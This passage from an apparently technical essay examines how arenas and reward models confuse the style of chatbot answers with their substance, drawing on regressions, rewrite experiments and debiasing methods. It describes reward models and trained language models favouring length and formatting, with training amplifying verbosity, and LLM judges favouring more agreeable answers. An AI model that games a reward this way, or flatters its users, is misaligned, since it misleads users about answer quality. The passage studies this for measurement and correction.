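L₀ and R²₀ are the lead and R² without the measured style attributes, and L₁ and R²₁ are the same quantities with them. R²max is what R² would be if the regression also included the missing attributes. The formula assumes that the missing attributes are as strongly related to the model as the measured ones, relative to their variance.

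In the A–B battles, A's win rate is 15 percentage points above one half without length and 7.5 with it, and R² rises from 0.09 to 0.13. Oster suggests setting R²max to 1.3 times the R² with controls, here 0.169, because at least 90% of results from randomised economics studies survive that standard. The corrected lead is then

7.5 − 7.5 × (0.169 − 0.13) / (0.13 − 0.09) = 0.2 percentage points

In this example, a modest amount of unmeasured style, related to A in the same way as length is, would eliminate A's lead.

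The result depends heavily on R²max, and there is no particular reason to apply a standard from economics to votes. An arena could estimate an upper limit by showing the same pair of answers to two raters. If they agreed 70% of the time, a regression with every relevant attribute could reach an R² of 0.40. But putting 0.40 into the formula reduces A's win rate to 7%, which is absurd. This treats everything the raters agree on as unmeasured style, although much of it is presumably substance. For a style adjustment, R²max should include only the missing *style* attributes, and estimating it requires knowing roughly how much of the raters' agreement is about style.

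Cinelli and Hazlett demonstrate their method on attitudes to peace in Darfur, and Oster tests hers on wages and child outcomes. Neither paper covers votes between chatbots. The calculations are easy to add to a leaderboard, though both methods would require a linear regression alongside the usual logistic one. The intervals that Arena and Scale AI publish reflect only sampling error, so a narrow interval around an adjusted rating does not rule out bias from a missing attribute.

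## Changing style while holding content fixed

An analyst who edits the answers directly doesn't have to guess how much an omitted attribute matters. If the analyst removes the bold type from a copy of an answer, the copy and the original are equally complete and correct, even if nobody has measured either quality. The analyst then randomly chooses which version each rater sees, so the presence of bold type doesn't depend on the rater, the prompt or the model. The comparison is free of omitted-attribute bias as long as the edit changed only the bold type.

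### The design, step by step

1. Collect real answers to the kinds of prompt the result should apply to.
2. Rewrite each answer to change one attribute. A program can delete the asterisks that mark bold type, but changing length or tone takes a person or a language model.
3. Check the content. Readers who don't know the purpose of the study list the claims in each version, and the analyst drops any pair whose lists differ.
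4. Randomise which version each rater sees, and on which side of the screen.
5. Compare the win rates.

There are two ways to carry out the fourth step. The simpler one shows raters both versions of the same answer side by side. This is efficient, but if the versions differ only in bold type, raters may vote on the bold type because they have nothing else to judge. The other way is closer to an arena. Two models answer the prompt, and a coin flip decides which answer to reformat. If the attribute has no effect, the reformatted answers win half of their votes, even if one model is much better than the other.

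Suppose the analyst wants to detect a win rate of 55%, which is a lead of 35 rating points. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of votes needed is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / (0.55 − 0.5)² ≈ 783

If ties make up 17% of votes, as on Arena, dropping them raises the number of votes needed from 783 to about 940. Collecting several votes from each rater would raise it further. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number needed, and detecting a 51% win rate takes about 19,600 votes. The votes should also cover many different answers, because 783 votes on one pair would only establish the effect for that pair.

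The arena-like version needs more votes to detect the same underlying effect, because differences in quality decide many of the comparisons. If one answer would win 75% of the time before reformatting, an attribute that adds 0.2 to the log-odds gives the reformatted answers a win rate of 53.8%, compared with 55% when the answers are equally good. Detecting a 53.8% win rate takes about 1,390 votes.

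### When a rewrite changes more than its target

Asking a language model to make an answer longer can change more than its length, whereas deleting asterisks changes only the formatting. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4o corrected typing errors even when they told it to change only the target attribute. In one example, they had it lengthen a casual forum reply about video games, written mostly without capital letters. The reward model ArmoRM scored the original at 0.117 and the longer version at 0.155. The longer version was also much better written, so the 0.038 difference may not be a reward for length alone.

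RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) corrects for this by rewriting twice. GPT-4o shortens its own longer version, and the analyst compares the two rewrites, ignoring the original. The shortened text scored 0.147, so the estimated effect of length falls from 0.038 to 0.007.

Let Re(y, 1) be answer y rewritten to have the attribute, Re(y, 0) be y rewritten to lack it, and R be the score. The estimate for one answer is

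R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks the attribute

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has it

and RATE averages these differences over all the answers. To see why the errors cancel, suppose the score is f(w) + g(e), where w is the target attribute and e stands for everything else that rewriting may disturb, such as spelling. Comparing a rewrite with the original gives

f(1) − f(0) + g(e₁) − g(e₀)

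where e₀ is the original spelling and e₁ the corrected spelling. The last two terms are the bias. Comparing two rewrites replaces e₀ with e₂, the spelling after another rewrite. If e₁ and e₂ come from the same distribution, g(e₁) − g(e₂) averages zero and only the effect of the attribute remains.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by estimating the effect of starting with a vowel, which should be zero. They added typing errors to only those reviews that started with a vowel. As they added more, the ordinary comparison and the single rewrite both made an opening vowel look increasingly harmful, while the double rewrite's estimate stayed near zero. In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the scorer and raised the share of long texts among the positive reviews from 50% to 100%. The ordinary comparison attributed more and more of the effect of sentiment to length,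 but the double rewrite's estimate again stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

The proof assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. With human votes, the second assumption is harder to meet exactly, because accidental differences add randomness to each comparison and pull the win rate towards 50%. But they don't systematically favour either version, so the direction of the result should still be right.

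The first assumption is the more serious problem, because a change that always accompanies the target doesn't cancel out. When GPT-4o gave a negative tone to a list of what a criminal justice degree prepares people to do, it produced a list of what the degree is unable to do. ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite. RATE would count this as a large effect of tone, although the first rewrite also reversed the claim.

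Length has the same problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates added length with a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version adds a recommendation of at least 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol. Shortening it again would probably remove both, so the content check in step 3 is still necessary after a double rewrite. It will reject many more pairs for length than for headings.

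### Experiments with human raters

Wu and Aji's study is the best-known experiment in which people judged deliberately altered answers. GPT-4 wrote twelve answers to each of 40 general questions, covering six kinds of answer at about 100 and about 50 words each. One kind was correct, three had factual errors of increasing severity, and two imitated learners of English who made spelling or grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, 377 workers judged all 5,280 ordered pairs, and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged 200 of them. Wu and Aji report the results as Elo ratings.

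| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammatical mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |

The crowd rated long answers with major errors 55 points above correct short ones, which implies that the long answers would win 58% of the time. One of the flawed answers recommended drinking ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. When Wu and Aji asked separately about accuracy, the crowd still rated correct short answers (963) barely above short ones with major errors (955).

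The result for grammar is much weaker than the study's summary suggests. Crowd raters put answers with major errors only 10 points above ungrammatical ones, a difference small enough to be noise. Experts put the ungrammatical answers 216 points ahead. They also preferred correct short answers to long ones with major errors, by 137 points. However, some expert ratings are based on as few as 28 comparisons and could easily be off by 65 points.

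The comparison between 100 and 50 words doesn't hold content fixed either, since the shorter answers could contain less information. Adding language mistakes comes closer to changing only style. In the crowd's judgments, correct answers would beat answers with spelling mistakes 57% of the time and answers with grammatical mistakes 61% of the time.

Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to the design described above. They used RATE's double rewrite to make 100 pairs for each of five attributes. The prompts for length, list structure and jargon were one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Leaving out ties and split votes, the majority preferred the more structured version in about 90% of pairs, the longer one in 34%, and the one with more jargon in 21%. Versions that agreed more with the user won about half the time. (The fifth attribute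 was vagueness, which three of the authors judged themselves, so they knew what the study was about.)

Counting only the majority's choice for each pair makes raters' preferences look stronger than they are. On length, an average of 72% of the raters agreed with the majority for each pair. If agreement was about the same whichever version won, the longer version received roughly 43% of individual votes. By the same estimate, the version with more structure received about 74% and the version with more jargon about 34%.

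People in the study were also instructed to "pay close attention to the content and formatting", which may have inflated the result for structure. The appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but it leaves some doubt about what the less structured versions looked like.

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human-written scientific texts with versions that a language model had been told to improve. They tended to prefer the rewrites, especially for clarity and excitement, but preferred the originals in a substantial share of cases. The rewrites changed many things at once, so the result can't be attributed to any one of them.

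### Comparing experiments with regression coefficients

Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 ordinary pairs from a collection used to train reward models, and the clearest comparison with their experiment is for jargon. When only one answer in an ordinary pair contained jargon, annotators chose it 54% of the time. In the experiment, the version with more jargon won 21% of the majority decisions. A likely reason is that in ordinary data, answers with technical terms are often more knowledgeable or thorough, and the experiment removes that advantage. For lists, the corresponding figures were 66% and about 90%, so ordinary data can overstate or understate the effect of a style feature. The raters and prompts also differed, so confounding may not account for all of either gap.

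There are also arena coefficients for length and lists. The table converts them into win rates for an answer one standard deviation ahead of an equally good rival on that feature. The Compar:IA figures come from a regression by Zilinskas and colleagues that includes formatting, length and language together.

| Attribute | Experiment, individual votes | Arena regression, 2024 | Compar:IA regression |
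|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | about 43% | 56.2% | 52.0% |
| More lists or structure | about 74% | 50.8% | 50.4% |
| More bold type | – | 50.5% | 52.6% |

The two methods give opposite directions for the effect of length, but they may both be right because they measure different things. Longer answers on an arena usually contain more content, whereas in the experiment GPT-4o was told to add only length, which mostly produces padding. This supports the suspicion that much of an arena's length coefficient reflects a preference for more complete answers.

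The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Padding a good sentence tends to make it clumsy, so raters may have disliked the clumsiness more than the length. One-sentence questions may also call for short answers. In the 2,500 ordinary pairs, the correlation between length and preference was about the same as in the experiment, which would be surprising if completeness explained the whole difference.

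The regressions and the experiment agree on the direction of the effect of lists but not on its size. An experimental rewrite restructures a whole answer, which may be a much larger change than one standard deviation in the number of list items. The regressions also attribute much of the effect that lists share with length and bold type to those two attributes. In the experiment, the two versions were otherwise nearly identical, so voters had little else to base their choice on. A regression coefficient and an experimental win rate are comparable only if the analyst also measures how much the rewrite changed the attribute, in the same units as the regression.

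### Experiments with LLM judges and reward models

Most of the published experiments use automatic judges, which are inexpensive to test. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had seven small open models answer prompts from Chatbot Arena. For each kind of formatting, they selected answers that contained it and made a copy of each without it, which gave 200 pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the formatted version won, counting ties as half a win. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic compare the two answers, and the other three judges are reward models that score each one.

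| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Link | Emoji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 87.3 | 86.8 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 75.0 | 97.3 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.0 | 50.5 | 27.0 | 55.0 |
| FsfairX 8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 64.5 | 15.0 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 77.5 | 84.0 | 62.0 | 28.0 |

All five reward models score responses higher for bold type, but their treatment of emoji ranges from a strong penalty to a near-total preference, so results for one are a poor guide to another. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained to remove several biases, but its preference for lists is stronger than the original's. Removing a link may also remove a source, so the results for links mix style with substance.

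Zhang and colleagues only removed formatting, so their results apply to answers that a model had formatted. Adding bold type to answers that had none could have a different effect, which is why Reber and colleagues recommend estimating the effects of adding and removing formatting separately.

*From Lists to Emojis* includes human evaluators among those biased towards formatting, but its only evidence about people is counts from ordinary votes. In 49,865 Arena votes, bold type appeared in 7.6% of preferred answers and 4.5% of rejected ones, and lists appeared in 38.8% and 31.7%. Those differences could arise because better models use more formatting. The 89.5% for GPT-4 Turbo doesn't measure the preferences of human voters, which can be quite different from a judge's. In Wu and Aji's experiment, the gap between correct and ungrammatical answers was 76 points for the crowd and 711 for GPT-4.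 In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, LLM judges chose the more agreeable version 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people. Reward models chose the longer version in 60% of pairs, while human majorities did so in 34%.

Reber and colleagues found that comparing long and short answers made reward models look much more sensitive to length than RATE did. They suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used RATE's double rewrite and still found a preference for length that people didn't share, so the bias seems to be real but smaller than people had thought.

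A related experiment varied how boldly a text presents fixed scientific results. Qiu, Chen and Li (2025), in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*, gave a language model the methods and results of machine-learning papers and had it write each abstract as 30 different personas, from a sleep-deprived PhD student to famous researchers. Each abstract had to be within 15 words of the original's length. GPT-4o then judged which of two abstracts made stronger claims, and the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model to turn 8,700 such judgements into a scale of rhetorical strength. The most cautious persona won 14% of comparisons against the papers' real abstracts, and the most assertive won 94%.

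These comparisons measure style rather than preference, because the judge was not asked which abstract was better. Comparing an abstract with 30 others based on the same results can largely distinguish a boastful paper from one with impressive results, which counting promotional words can't do. An arena could measure the tone of answers in the same way, but it would need many extra rewrites. Qiu and colleagues also report that bolder framing predicts more citations and media attention after controlling for peer-review evaluations, but that finding comes from an ordinary regression.

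### The trials Arena planned

When Arena introduced style control in August 2024, Li and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis was observational and said they looked forward to "running prospective randomized trials to assess the effect of length, markdown, and more". The follow-up on tone and emoji by Chen and colleagues in April 2025 was another regression. None of the research posts that Arena published between November 2025 and November 2026 reports a randomised trial of style. The closest in name is the "causal evaluation" of June 2026, which Arena uses to estimate the contribution of an AI agent's components. As of early December 2026, Arena doesn't appear to have published the trials it planned, and no other arena seems to have published one on its own voters.

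Arena could easily test the effect of bold type by removing it from one of the two answers, chosen at random, without changing any words. The effect may be small. If removing bold type changed the log-odds of winning by 0.019, the size of Arena's 2024 coefficient, detecting the change would take about 87,000 votes even if every pair were evenly matched. That is less than 1% of the 9.2 million votes behind Arena's text leaderboard. Length would be much harder to test, because Arena would have to rewrite answers while visitors waited, and each rewrite could add or remove content.

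## Adding measures of substance to the decomposition

Rewriting an answer to a new length usually changes its content. Researchers can instead leave the answers unchanged, score the substance of each one, and add those scores to the regression alongside the style attributes. The length coefficient then measures how preference varies with length among answers with the same scores for correctness, completeness and relevance.

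### The joint regression

Let z stand for the style differences between two answers and q for the differences in their substance scores. The joint regression is

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γz + λq

where λ contains a *substance coefficient* for each score, such as correctness or completeness.

Adding q changes the meaning of the model coefficients. In an ordinary style-adjusted ranking, β_A includes whatever A gains by being right. Here that gain moves into λq, and β_A keeps only the appeal that neither the style attributes nor the substance scores explain. Ranking models by β would therefore remove substance as well as style. A ranking that removes only style should use

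β_m + λ × (model m's average substance scores)

where every model's average covers the same prompts.

In the invented battles between A and B, completeness rose in exact proportion to length, so the regression couldn't separate the reward for one from the reward for the other. Suppose instead that the two don't rise in exact proportion, and that the analyst can grade completeness accurately. The regression can then separate the two rewards, and removing the reward for length lowers A's average advantage of 111 rating points by only 13.

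*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* fits a similar regression to ratings from 1 to 100 that 1,396 people gave to competing answers to their own prompts. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 3.69 for similarity in meaning to the prompt, 1.93 for lists and headings, and 1.58 for coherence. Model identity and screen position explained 19.5% of the variation within a conversation. Adding seven features meant to capture qualities such as factuality and helpfulness raised that to 22.6%. Adding five others instead, including length and formatting, raised it to 23.1%, and adding both sets raised it to 25.6%. The two sets therefore overlap little in the variation they explain, but some features in the first set were very crude. For example, the measure of "factual and informative" counted numbers and capitalised words, so the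 length coefficient could still include a lot of unmeasured substance.

### Where the scores come from

An answer key is the cleanest measure of substance, since a grader can apply it without reacting to the layout. But it covers only questions with a checkable answer, and it doesn't assess the explanation. Programs can also check correctness by running code or checking a formula, but they don't always measure what people reward. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to predict which answers the askers on a mathematics forum had accepted. Automatic correctness checks reached an AUC of at most 0.55. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted answer scores above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. A language model's scores on criteria such as whether every inference is justified reached about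 0.65. Informal proofs are hard to check by program, so the low AUC of the automatic checks is weak evidence that the askers didn't care about correctness.

Experts can grade completeness and relevance as well, but few arenas could afford to have them grade every answer. A practical compromise is to have experts grade a random sample and use their grades to correct a cheaper score for the rest. This score usually comes from an LLM judge with a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. Fradkin and colleagues' estimates from Arena votes already include an accuracy score of this kind. The judge is limited by its knowledge, because it can't mark down an error that it would make itself.

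In their study of citations, Hou and colleagues measured substance without grading the answers. They used a language model's representation of the words to estimate how much of answer A's content also appears in answer B, and counted the rest as A's *unique content*. In the *SciArena* votes, one standard deviation more unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 percentage points. With unique content and citations in the regression, extra length had no detectable effect (−1.2 points). *SciArena*'s own analysis had found that voters modestly favored longer answers, so length may have been a proxy for content in that analysis, but the two regressions also differ in other ways.

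Hou and colleagues' second dataset, *ResearchQA*, gives the opposite result. Across 169 comparisons, length raised the chance of winning by 21.4 points and unique content had no significant effect. But the same two models wrote every pair, and the regression had no term for which model wrote which answer. If one model wrote longer and better answers, the estimated effect of length would include the effect of that model's quality. The preference for varied sources but fewer citations appeared in both datasets, even after controlling for length and content. Unique content is still a poor measure of substance, because it includes invented claims as well as true ones.

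### The halo problem

People who like one thing about an answer tend to rate its other qualities more highly. Psychologists call this the *halo effect*, and *Abstract Priorities* traces it to work by Thorndike in 1920. The effect is a serious problem for the joint regression, because a substance score that rises with good presentation partly measures style.

Participants in *Abstract Priorities* rated how factual and informative their chosen answer was. Those ratings rose with the answer's length but hardly at all with its count of numbers and names. Answers with lists and headings also tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. Longer answers often contain more facts, so the link with length isn't clear proof of a halo effect. A 2024 study by Hosking and others, which the paper cites, gives more direct evidence. It found that people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were.

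Suppose that a grader adds h units of completeness for every extra unit of length, so that

measured q = true q + hz

Substituting this into the regression gives

γz + λ(measured q − hz) = (γ − λh)z + λ × measured q

The halo lowers the length coefficient by λh and shifts that amount to substance. Random grading errors instead shrink the substance coefficient, so the length coefficient again includes part of the reward for completeness. The table shows both effects for the battles between A and B. The halo is 0.2 units, and the random errors vary as much as the part of completeness that length doesn't predict.

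| Completeness scores | Length coefficient | Points credited to length | Points credited to completeness | A's lead after removing length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 55 | – | 56 |
| Accurate | 0.124 | 13 | 42 | 98 |
| With a halo | −0.036 | −4 | 58 | 114 |
| With random errors | 0.324 | 34 | 21 | 77 |

With the halo, raters appear to dislike length slightly, and A's "style-free" lead is larger than its unadjusted lead. Someone who saw only that regression might conclude that style hardly matters.

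The rewriting experiments can be used to measure h. If a judge gives an answer a higher score for correctness with bold type than without it, the difference is the halo from bold type, and the analyst can subtract it. Removing formatting before grading also helps. Asking the voters to rate correctness does not help, because style may win votes by making an answer seem correct.

LLM judges also react to surface details that they haven't checked. Hou and colleagues altered only the reference lists of the *ResearchQA* answers and asked four judges to choose again. Replacing the publication years with wrong ones lowered the judges' preference for an answer. All four reacted more strongly to wrong years in the past than to years in the future, by 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points, although a judge that was checking dates should object most to a paper from the future.

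### Agreement with votes is a poor test of a judge

Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Style over Substance: A Shortcut Audit of Emotion-Description Preference Evaluation* that predicting human votes well isn't enough to validate an LLM judge, although analysts often use that test. In each of 1,625 comparisons, a person had chosen the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in a video. A judge trained on the text, video and sound scored 66.8 out of 100 at predicting those choices. A logistic regression given only the length of each description and which model wrote it scored 65.8. Length alone scored 56.1, so most of the regression's predictive power came from knowing which model wrote each description.

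People may still have chosen on substance. A model that usually describes emotions more accurately will usually win, so its name can predict votes because it reflects accuracy. Yang and colleagues also reject the conclusion that the preferences are inherently stylistic. But the audit shows that a judge can match this level of agreement without checking the video, and giving the judges video made no detectable difference when the descriptions were of similar length.

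When a person preferred the description from the model that usually loses, the trained judges still chose the usual winner's description 63% to 80% of the time. Some of those human labels may be mistakes, since each came from one annotator. Even so, anyone who wants to use a judge's scores as q should first compare the judge with a predictor that has no access to the content.

Yang and colleagues then trained a judge whose content score was nearly uncorrelated with length and with each model's usual win rate. The text version fell to 50.5, about the level of guessing. They warn that the procedure "might remove legitimate quality signals" that vary with style. That seems likely here, because if the better models also have a recognisable style, removing everything that predicts a model's win rate also removes evidence of their better quality.

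### Discovering attributes instead of naming them

The regressions so far need a list of attributes chosen in advance. Several methods search the answers for attributes instead.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) starts with pairs of answers and the votes on them. A language model proposes principles that could explain each vote, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then uses each principle to predict the votes, and the method keeps the principles with the most correct predictions minus incorrect ones. The output is a short "constitution" in plain English.

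On held-out human votes from AlpacaEval, a judge with a constitution did about as well as the same judge without one. The judge already agreed with most of those votes, so this result isn't very informative. Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels and repeated the test. The judge agreed with 34% of one half of the reversed votes without a constitution, and with 61% when given a constitution derived from the other half. The method can evidently learn preferences that the judge doesn't share.

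The method also found principles that few people would state as goals. Choosing the answer that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57% of the Arena votes to which that principle applied, and choosing a numbered list matched 62%. But the method tests each principle separately, so the figure for lists includes some of the voters' preference for length and for other features that often accompany lists.

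In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) avoid part of that problem with a regression. They convert each answer in a pair into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one embedding from the other. A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, re-expresses the difference as 32 features, of which about four are active for any pair. A language model reads examples and names each feature. A logistic regression then estimates each feature's effect on the votes, controlling for the difference in length between the answers.

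Across seven datasets, the features predicted votes with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the full text. They captured about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. In Arena votes, heavy formatting raised the chance of winning by 19 percentage points at equal length, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. When Movva and colleagues reversed votes that had favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points. Most style adjustments produce much smaller changes, but reversing votes replaces the voters' judgement with the analyst's.

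The method can't measure whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues leave out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness. The names of the features can also mislead. In one dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that raters disliked these answers because sustainability had nothing to do with their questions, not because they were hostile to environmentalism, so the "sustainability" feature seems to have measured irrelevance.

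Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, combine discovery with a choice model. A language model compares pairs of texts and states in its own words how they differ and which text is stronger on each point. A second step groups these comments into features. If Δ is the true difference between two texts on feature k, then

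P(the judge mentions k) = σ(ln(2 cosh Δ) + c_k)

P(the judge favours the first text, given a mention) = σ(Δ + b)

Here c_k is how readily the judge mentions the feature in general, and b is its preference for whichever text comes first. The function ln(2 cosh Δ) grows with the size of the difference in either direction, so when the judge doesn't mention a feature, that is evidence that the texts are similar on it. For example, with c_k = −2 and b = 0, the judge mentions the feature 21% of the time when the texts are equal. When they differ by 2, it mentions the feature 50% of the time, and when it does, it favours the stronger text 88% of the time. The output is a score for every text on every feature, with a confidence interval.

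In a test on 200 artificial cover letters, the method recovered all 16 features that Arnaudo and colleagues had planted, while a strong language model that read all the letters at once found 13. They then applied the method to a Reddit forum where people say which replies changed their minds. The 29 features it discovered predicted the persuasive reply in 62.6% of 800 held-out pairs, compared with 59.3% for length alone and 63.8% for more than 3,000 hand-built features. The advantage over length is small, and the 95% intervals overlap. It is not yet known how well the method predicts votes between chatbots. A feature such as "evidence and cases" also records that a reply offers evidence but doesn't show that the evidence is true.

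### How much the scores leave out

Even a thorough rubric misses part of what people value. Spangher and colleagues estimated how much, using 2.8 million texts and real-world verdicts such as acceptances, prizes and upvotes. They divide preference into four parts:

preference = verifiable + articulable + tacit + noise and personal taste

A program can check the *verifiable* part. The *articulable* part needs a written criterion and a language model to apply it. The *tacit* part is what a model trained directly on the texts and verdicts can predict beyond both. To measure the parts, Spangher and colleagues compared three predictors, one with programs only, one with programs and rubrics, and one that also read the full text. The share that programs and rubrics explain together is

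(AUC with programs and rubrics − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

For upvotes on short stories, the two AUCs were 0.665 and 0.792, so the share is 57%. Programs and rubrics together explained at least 85% of shared preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Programs alone explained from 13% to 80%. The tacit part was largest when crowds voted and smallest when experts picked winners. Arenas also rely on crowds, so the tacit part may be large there too, though most of these texts were written by people and none of the verdicts were votes between chatbots.

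The tacit part is hard to classify as style or substance. Two annotators examined texts that the full model rated highly and the rubrics did not, and found that clear writing and surprising turns were among the most common features. Many analysts would count clear writing as style, but readers have good reason to value it.

Before comparing the predictors, Spangher and colleagues removed the influence of variables they considered spurious, including length in some tasks. They caution that this changes what the result measures, since a model fitted within groups of similar length predicts choices only among texts of similar length. Removing these variables can also remove some of the influence of quality, for the reason Yang and colleagues give. On the short stories, removing about 70 such variables lowered the full model's AUC by 0.05, and we can't tell from the votes alone how much of that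 drop came from removing the influence of quality.

### When people ask for the length they reward

A joint regression can still treat something users want as a bias. *Abstract Priorities* checked this for length by searching participants' written comments for requests for longer or shorter answers. About 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at least once, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. By this estimate, someone who always asked for shorter answers would give length almost no weight, compared with the average of 5.56 rating points per standard deviation.

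The pattern also held when the analysis used only requests from earlier conversations, so participants weren't just explaining ratings they had already given. Their priorities among broad qualities such as factuality and creativity didn't predict the weight they gave to length. Part of the length effect therefore reflects a real preference about length that a survey of broad priorities would miss.

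The size of that part is unclear. Few participants made such requests consistently, and a typical difference between participants in their requests changed the weight on length by only 0.78 points. The search also found only about a fifth of the requests, and comments in the same conversation had no detectable relationship with the ratings. The answers came from models of late 2023 and were short, with a median of 57 words. Asking for more detail makes sense at that length, and fewer people may want longer answers from current models.

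An arena could apply the same idea by giving length a separate coefficient when the user asks for a short or detailed answer. The adjustment could then remove only the effect of length that the user didn't request.

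## Removing style effects from reward models

A ranking only reflects how style affects votes, but training on the same votes can make a language model's style more extreme. If a reward model fitted to those votes scores responses higher for being longer, the language model can easily raise its score by writing more.

### How training amplifies a small preference

Amplification of length bias can begin in the reward model. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained an ordinary reward model on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations ranked by people. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The reward model matched their choice in 86.8% of those pairs, but in only 39.3% of the pairs where people preferred the shorter answer. It therefore chose the longer answer in about 78% of all test pairs. A predictor given only the lengths would maximise its accuracy by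 choosing the longer answer every time.

Training the language model amplifies style effects a second time. Developers usually maximise the reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. At the optimum, the model's probability of writing each answer is its original probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely at first, but the longer one gets 0.1 more reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would prefer the longer answer 52.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, the trained model writes it 2.7 times as often as the shorter one, and with β = 0.05, 7.4 times as often.

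In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train a small model on dialogue data. Preferred answers in the data averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, but the trained model's own answers were about twice as long.

DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but the trained model implies one:

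implicit reward = β × ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability that the trained model writes answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability before training. On the training answers, this implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On answers the trained model wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance. A reward can therefore look unbiased on the training answers and still favour longer answers among those the trained model writes.

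### Giving length its own output

*ODIN*'s remedy is to change the reward model during training. The reward model has two outputs, or *heads*, which use the same internal representation of the answer. One is for quality (q) and the other for length (l). Training minimises the sum of three losses:

ranking loss = −ln σ((q + l for the preferred answer) − (q + l for the rejected answer))

length loss = |correlation of q with length| − correlation of l with length

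orthogonality loss = |W_q · W_l|

The ranking loss trains the two heads to predict the votes together. The length loss trains the length head's output to correlate with the token count and the quality head's output not to. W_q and W_l are the weights that the heads apply to the shared representation, and the third loss penalizes the heads for using the same part of it. The developer then discards the length head and trains the language model on q alone.

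This reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to about 0.01, while accuracy on held-out votes fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. The overall drop was small because two larger changes partly offset each other: accuracy fell from 86.8% to 82.4% where people preferred the longer answer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% where they preferred the shorter one.

Those figures also imply that the quality head still scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of pairs, more often than people preferred it. A likely reason is that the length loss measures correlation across answers to many different prompts, with preferred and rejected answers in separate groups. It never compares two answers to the same prompt, so a preference for the longer one can remain.

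*ODIN* compared its trained language models with models trained on an ordinary reward plus a length penalty. Eight college students preferred the *ODIN* models at each of three matched lengths, and scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks hardly changed. None of these tests shows whether the models began to leave out detail when a prompt needed it. The experiments also used Vicuna 7B, a 2023 model, so they are mainly of historical interest.

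### Subtracting the average reward at each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that

reward = calibrated reward + bias(length)

and estimate the bias from the average reward of answers of about the same length. This requires plenty of answers at every length and a bias that changes gradually. It also requires the calibrated reward not to depend on length, which is a much stronger assumption. When it fails because longer answers are more complete, calibration over-corrects, just as a style-adjusted ranking does.

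To estimate the average, Huang and colleagues use *locally weighted regression*. For each answer, it fits a straight line to the rewards of answers with similar lengths and reads off the line's height at that answer's length. An answer at distance t from the target gets the weight

(1 − (t/d)³)³

where d is the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood. Suppose, with invented rewards, that the whole dataset is five answers to one prompt and that the neighbourhood reaches the farthest answer:

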